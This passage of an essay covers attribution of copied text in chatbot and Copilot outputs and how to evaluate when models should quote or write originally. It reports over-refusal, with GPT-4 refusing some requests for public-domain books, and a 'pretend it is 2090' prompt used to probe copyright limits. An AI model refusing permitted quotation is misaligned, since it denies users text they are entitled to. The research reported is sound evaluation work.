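Liu and colleagues warn that the documents the tool displays are not citations and didn't necessarily cause the model to write the words. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool displayed a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo shouts that line in a 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so a user who credited the fan would probably credit the wrong writer. Merging can also mislead because, as Barmina and colleagues point out, two overlapping matches from different documents can become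 one long highlight that occurs in neither. Their version, SimpleTrace, labels each document as a full or partial match.

### Showing the licence instead of blocking the code

Programmers have had a commercial tool of this kind for several years. GitHub first responded to copied code in Copilot with the filter that hides matching suggestions. In *Preview* (2022), the company conceded that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and promised to show programmers the matching code. GitHub (2023) explained that some programmers might want to learn from the original or credit its author, while others might rather use the existing software than copy part of it into their own.

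A programmer can now choose between blocking matches and seeing them with a reference. The search covers billions of files and must finish in 10 to 20 milliseconds. If a programmer accepts a suggestion that matches, GitHub records the address of each matching file and its licence, or "NOASSERTION" if it found no licence. The licence matters because some licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release the program's source on the same terms. Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot Adds Code Referencing Tool in Beta* cites GitHub's finding that matches occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

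Copilot's coding agent, which works on its own in the background, attributes matches instead of blocking them. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent highlights matches in its session log even if a customer has chosen to block them. This helps only if somebody reads the log, and people use a background agent partly to avoid watching it work.

### A quotation or a warning

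A chatbot provider could run a similar search on every answer. The software could then put quotation marks around a copied sentence and add a link, for example in an encyclopedia-style explanation, where Aerni and colleagues found the most overlap with the web. This would most help the student with the page of Dickens, who could keep the passage as a marked quotation or replace it. Because the book is in the public domain, naming Dickens would resolve the only objection to using it.

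Attribution helps much less with the new story that contains a paragraph from a modern novel. A footnote would acknowledge the copying, but the user wanted an original story and the novelist hasn't licensed the paragraph. In that case, the provider should have the model rewrite the passage, or at least warn the user before she publishes it. GitHub's choice between blocking and attribution suits code because so much public code comes with a licence that permits reuse, which most modern novels lack.

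Tracing also requires access to the right texts. OLMoTrace works because the Allen Institute publishes its training data. A company that keeps its data secret could still search it privately and show users only a title and a link. This would avoid another problem Liu and colleagues raise, that the tool can expose copyrighted or personal material. But a log connecting answers to particular books would also be strong evidence for the books' copyright owners in a lawsuit, so providers may prefer not to create one. Copilot doesn't need the training data because it searches public code on GitHub, whether or not the model trained on it. For prose, the nearest equivalent is a search engine or a library of scanned books.

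Exact search fails when text has been lightly reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but far worse than another method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files share. Preston's reworded borrowings from the Guardian would break up matches in the same way.

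Popular passages have the opposite problem of too many matches. When a phrase occurs in more than ten places, OLMoTrace displays ten of them at random, so a search for a line of the Gettysburg Address might return ten blogs and no reliable text of the speech. In one of GitHub's examples, a standard beginners' exercise matches a file with no known licence and another under the GPL. You can't tell from the log which programmer wrote it first, or whether either copied it.

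The system isn't allowed to use some works. Recski and colleagues left out about 5,000 of 120,000 papers because other publishers hosted them and the archive's licence didn't cover them. According to Search Engine Journal, many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block AI companies from their sites and lifted the blocks only for the test. In *Like Company v. Google*, the Advocate General would count evading a paywall against the provider. A critic can avoid this problem by uploading the page from her own copy of the novel. Someone who wants the lyrics of a current song usually has no page to upload, so the provider would need a licence from the publishers or from a lyrics service that already has one.

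## How success would be measured

A chatbot that handles quotation well supplies a passage when the user wants it and otherwise uses its own words. Counting copied text can't measure this, so an evaluation has to vary the request while keeping the passage the same.

### Matched prompts

The simplest test uses the kind of prompt pair already proposed for training. One prompt requests the passage, and the other asks for new writing on the same subject, where a model that has memorized the passage might reproduce it without being asked.

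| Passage | Prompt that requests the words | Prompt that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The novel's sentence about the biscuit tin | "Quote the sentence about the biscuit tin" | "Write a scene in which a widow hides her savings" |
| The opening of the Gettysburg Address | "How does the Gettysburg Address begin?" | "Write a speech to dedicate a war cemetery" |

Two rates then summarize a model's performance: the share of requested quotations it provides and the share of other prompts it answers with copied text.

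The tests in *ParaPO* aren't matched in this way. Chen and colleagues tested quotation on public-domain books and poems, and copying on other material, so a model could do well on both by reciting famous works and avoiding everything else, whatever the request. On matched tests, that model would wrongly put Lincoln's words into the new speech and withhold the novel's sentence from the critic. The *ParaPO* results for quotation and creative writing are also in different units, a share of requests and a share of 11-word runs, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

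Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used a similar design to test whether models know when to use a tool. They crossed two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. All four questions draw on the same knowledge of tools and rooms. Whether a tool is a good choice depends on the room, so a model that ignores the room can't do well. They also confirmed that a simple program trained on the wording of the questions did no better than chance on new situations. The equivalent check for quotation is a program that looks for the word "quote", and the test should include enough prompts where that word is misleading to make the program fail.

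The developer first has to confirm that the model can recite each passage. If the model never memorized the biscuit-tin sentence, that alone explains why the sentence is missing from the new scene. A fair comparison of two models uses passages that both can recite.

No published benchmark appears to use such pairs, though several contain part of the design. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German public law, asked 32 models for the exact wording of 200 statutory provisions. German copyright doesn't cover statutes, so a model has no copyright reason to refuse. The same models wrote opinions on 81 exam cases, and the researchers searched these for text from the official solutions. The longest run of words an opinion shared with the solution to its case had a median length of seven, compared with five for solutions to other cases. The few opinions with unusually long matches had quoted the exam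 question, a statute or a court. *GPBam* therefore tests both requested and unrequested copying, but with different texts.

The 2024 benchmark *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* asks models to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate copyrighted text. It treats compliance as a violation, so it has no prompts for which quoting is the right response.

In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) divided the average amount of text in each model's long matches with 20 protected books by the average for 20 public-domain books. GPT-4 produced about 775 characters per protected book and 33,034 per public-domain book, a ratio of 0.023. Alpaca, a much smaller model, produced 3.6 and 158.5, a ratio of 0.022. The ratios are nearly identical even though GPT-4 reproduced about 200 times as much public-domain text, so reporting only the ratio can hide the difference a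 user would notice most.

### Two models and two winners

Suppose two models each answer 100 requests to quote and 100 matched requests for new text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requested quotations delivered | 90 | 60 |
| Unrequested copies | 20 | 2 |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| *d*′ | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| *c* | −0.22 | 0.90 |

Model A wins on the difference between the rates, but B wins on *d*′, an index from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. The theory supposes that each prompt gives the model some amount of evidence that the user wants the passage, and that the model copies when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for requests to quote and another, equally wide, for requests for new text. The index *d*′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations,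 and the criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the rate of delivered quotations, *F* is the rate of unrequested copies, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, *z*(0.90) is 1.282 and *z*(0.20) is −0.842, so *d*′ is about 2.12. For B, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.02) is −2.054, so *d*′ is about 2.31. B scores higher because the conversion stretches the scale near zero and one, so lowering the copy rate from 20% to 2% raises *d*′ slightly more than lowering the quotation rate from 90% to 60% reduces it.

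The two models differ mainly in caution. If A's threshold were raised until it delivered only 60 quotations, the theory predicts about 3 unrequested copies, compared with B's 2. A provider can probably change a model's caution more easily than its ability to tell the requests apart. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to 13 models' refusals of dangerous requests. Every model refused more readily under system prompts that prioritized refusing than under prompts that prioritized answering. Their ability to separate safe from unsafe requests changed less, and the direction varied by model. A system prompt requiring originality may similarly suppress the critic's quotation along with the unwanted copy.

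A single accuracy figure would hide which kind of error a model makes. On a test of when to call a tool, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5 mini scored 0.64 (Dong et al.). Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

With only 100 prompts of each kind, neither ranking of A and B is secure. A's lead of 0.12 in the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about 0.14. If B had made four unrequested copies instead of two, its *d*′ would have been 2.00, below A's. The index also fails at extreme rates, because a model that made no unrequested copies would score infinity. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

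### What each mistake costs

Suppose the models handle 10,000 conversations, 1 percent of users request a quotation, and the models make mistakes at the same rates as in the test.

| | Missed quotations | Unrequested copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1,980 |
| Model B | 40 | 198 |

The real number of copies would be much lower, since the test prompts are designed to lead towards memorized passages and most conversations aren't. But the comparison still depends heavily on how often users request quotations. A misses 30 fewer quotations but makes 1,782 more unrequested copies, so it is the better choice only if a missed quotation is at least 59 times as bad as an unrequested copy. If the two were equally bad, A would do better only where more than 37.5 percent of users wanted a quotation, as they might on a poetry archive's website.

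Neither *d*′ nor the difference between the rates accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is, so neither is enough to choose a model. Someone has to judge that, preferably before seeing the results. A novelist and a critic will disagree, and the harm from a copy also depends on its length and on whether the user publishes it. If a provider discloses its judgments, outsiders can at least object to them.

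Measuring success also requires knowing how often users request quotations, which is hard to measure for rare requests. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the parties argued in April 2025 about how many of Claude's records to examine. For planning, Anthropic assumed that 0.006 percent of the records were relevant, such as requests for song lyrics. At that rate, its proposed sample of one million records would contain about 60 relevant ones. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records, including about 1,470 relevant ones, which would cut the relative margin of error from 25 to 5 percent, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Sampling Protocol to Address Publishers’ RFPs 50-51* (2025). They accepted Anthropic's rate only for the calculation and objected to using one rate for many kinds of prompt.

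Lyrics are only one kind of quotation, and nobody had measured the 0.006 percent figure. But if all requests to quote were that rare, a missed quotation would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as an unrequested copy to justify choosing A.

### Scoring the quotation itself

A delivered quotation can still be wrong or useless. Five further scores cover the ways in which the critic's request might fail.

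| Score | The answer passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Every word matches an accepted edition | "Beneath" instead of "under" |
| Marking | The marks enclose the copied words and nothing else | The chatbot's own comment appears inside the quotation marks |
| Attribution | The author and the work are correct | It credits another novelist |
| Length | It includes what she needs and little more | It supplies the whole page |
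| Over-refusal | It doesn't withhold text that it may supply | It offers a summary instead |

An evaluation should report the five measures separately, along with the share of answers that pass them all, because an average would let a correct name make up for a wrong word. Small weaknesses add up. If 90 percent of A's 90 quotations were exact, 90 percent of those were marked correctly, and 90 percent of those named the right author, only about 66 would be usable.

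To measure whether quotations are exact, an evaluator has to decide in advance which differences to ignore. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) checked whether parents' words quoted in a model's report appeared in the transcript, after standardizing the characters and removing spaces. Gemini 3 Flash passed for 40.6 percent of its quotations and GPT-5.4 for 46.9 percent. When differences in punctuation were also ignored, both rose to 59.4 percent, a gain of almost 19 points for Gemini. The test used only ten interviews, and the instructions didn't demand exact wording, so these figures are weak evidence of what the models can do.

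Exact quotation and unrequested copying also need different matching rules. Mueller and colleagues allowed isolated changed words and found 52.5 percent more long matches than with an exact search. Most of the differences came from British and American spelling, variations between editions or single omitted words. Such tolerance helps find copying in a new story, but it would accept a wrong word, such as "beneath", in a quotation. ROUGE-L, which *GPBam* uses, has a related problem because it can give partial credit to both a misquotation and an honest paraphrase. The *GPBam* prompt sensibly includes an instruction to summarize any provision the model can't reproduce, and a better metric would give such a summary more credit than invented wording.

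The right length for a quotation depends on its purpose. In the test on medical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues found that quotations supported long claims less often than short ones. Claude Sonnet 5's quotations fully supported 68.8 percent of its claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 25.3 percent of those with 35 words or more. Longer claims usually contain more details to support. Human raters could mark the words each request needs, and the score could penalize missing and surplus words. None of the quotation benchmarks discussed here does this for literature.

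To count over-refusals accurately, people need to read a sample of the answers. *SHIELD* (2024) detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which can miscount them. In a small sample that Mueller and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4 sometimes declined to supply a protected text and then supplied a long passage of it anyway. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, models sometimes didn't repeat a text but also didn't say that they were refusing. When Mueller and colleagues read a sample of answers, they found that GPT-4 had refused 18 to 19 percent of the requests for public-domain books.

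### Permission as a separate score

A chatbot that prints the full lyrics of a current song has done what the user asked but may well have infringed copyright, so compliance with the request and compliance with the law need separate scores. Not all copying of protected text should count as a failure, either. The song publishers' *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". Taken literally, this would make a critic's 40-word quotation an error, even though it may be lawful.

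Each prompt needs a legal label for each country: permitted, not permitted or disputed. Supplying the first chapter of *The Murder at the Vicarage* is permitted in the United States but not in Britain, so a chatbot that supplies it everywhere passes in the United States and fails in Britain.

Many lawyers would object that software can't score fair use. Courts weigh four factors, and Beebe, a law professor who analysed 579 fair use opinions from 435 cases, found that the effect on the market still dominates the results. That factor depends on facts outside the text. Experts also disagree about other legal questions. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each description of an AI system complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions. *GPBam* cites research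 in which many examiners marked the same law-exam answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18.

Existing software doesn't resolve this objection. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, had a language model rate texts on the EU's conditions for quotation. Their tool, PSALM, combines the ratings into one score, giving the most weight to purpose and to whether the text contains a recognizable quotation, and little weight to earlier publication. But EU law requires every condition to be met, so a careful quotation from a leaked manuscript could score well and still be unlawful. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts need to validate the scores. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a fair use assistant from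 209 cases. Their preliminary tests examined which precedents it retrieves, not whether it can predict a ruling.

Lawyers can label the evaluation's prompts beforehand, so that the software only has to compare each answer with its label. Many labels are easy. No lawyer will dispute that an American may copy the Gettysburg Address, and few would defend a website that posts a current song's full lyrics without a licence or comment. Sag's *Fairly Useful* tested whether facts known before trial predict the outcome, and concluded that even in litigated cases fair use is more consistent than people commonly assume. Disputes that reach a judgment are probably also harder than average, because people with hopeless cases tend to settle or never sue.

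Research on privacy policies suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how clear the cases are. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), software based on language models labelled passages correctly 81.3 percent of the time where three human annotators had agreed, but only 57.7 percent where they hadn't. The software was wrong on nearly one in five of even the clear cases, which is a good reason to have lawyers write the labels. The first step would be to measure how often lawyers agree about quotations in chatbot answers, which nobody seems to have done.

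The objection therefore holds for disputed cases, such as a decorative epigraph, but not for clear ones. Dropping the disputed cases would exclude the requests that a cautious provider will probably refuse most often. Evaluators can still report how often a chatbot refuses them without calling any answer correct.

### Harder prompts

For a prompt such as "Write something like the opening of *Moby-Dick*", five raters should independently say what response they would want. If all five want new prose, that can be the prompt's label. If they split three to two, the evaluation should accept either a new opening with an offer to quote Melville's or a short clarifying question. Gupta and Tanwisuth put clarification in its own category so that it doesn't count as a refusal.

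Replacing the raters with several language models would be cheaper but could produce false confidence. In the privacy study, three models had an agreement score of 0.858, while trained human annotators scored as low as 0.49 on a similar scale for ambiguous categories. According to the paper, the models probably share training data and may make the same mistakes.

To test the effect of false purposes, evaluators can make the same request with no stated purpose, with a plausible one, and with one that the conversation contradicts, such as when a self-described reviewer asks for chapter two as soon as she has chapter one. They would then report how many more words the model reproduces when a purpose is stated. Mueller and colleagues included a crude version of this test, in which they told the chatbot to pretend the year was 2090, presumably so that copyright would seem to have expired. A stated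 purpose alone shouldn't change a prompt's legal label. The US Supreme Court said in *Warhol* that a stated intent isn't enough to make a use transformative, as the publishers note in their motion.

*ParaPO*, *GPBam* and the tests by Mueller and colleagues all score one prompt at a time. To test longer conversations, an evaluator can repeat the matched prompts many messages after the user asks for original writing, and count the copied words across the whole conversation.

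Testing in other languages takes more than translating the prompts. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a rule that looks for 11-word runs has to count characters instead. A Spanish speaker who asks for the Gettysburg Address may want Lincoln's English or a published translation.

The developer also needs to test the model on works that weren't used in post-training. Some should be works the model memorized before then, to show whether it has learned to follow the request or only how to handle particular passages. Others should have been published after all its training ended. If a user asks for a quotation from one of these, a model without web search should say it doesn't have the text. Any long quotation it gives is almost certainly invented.
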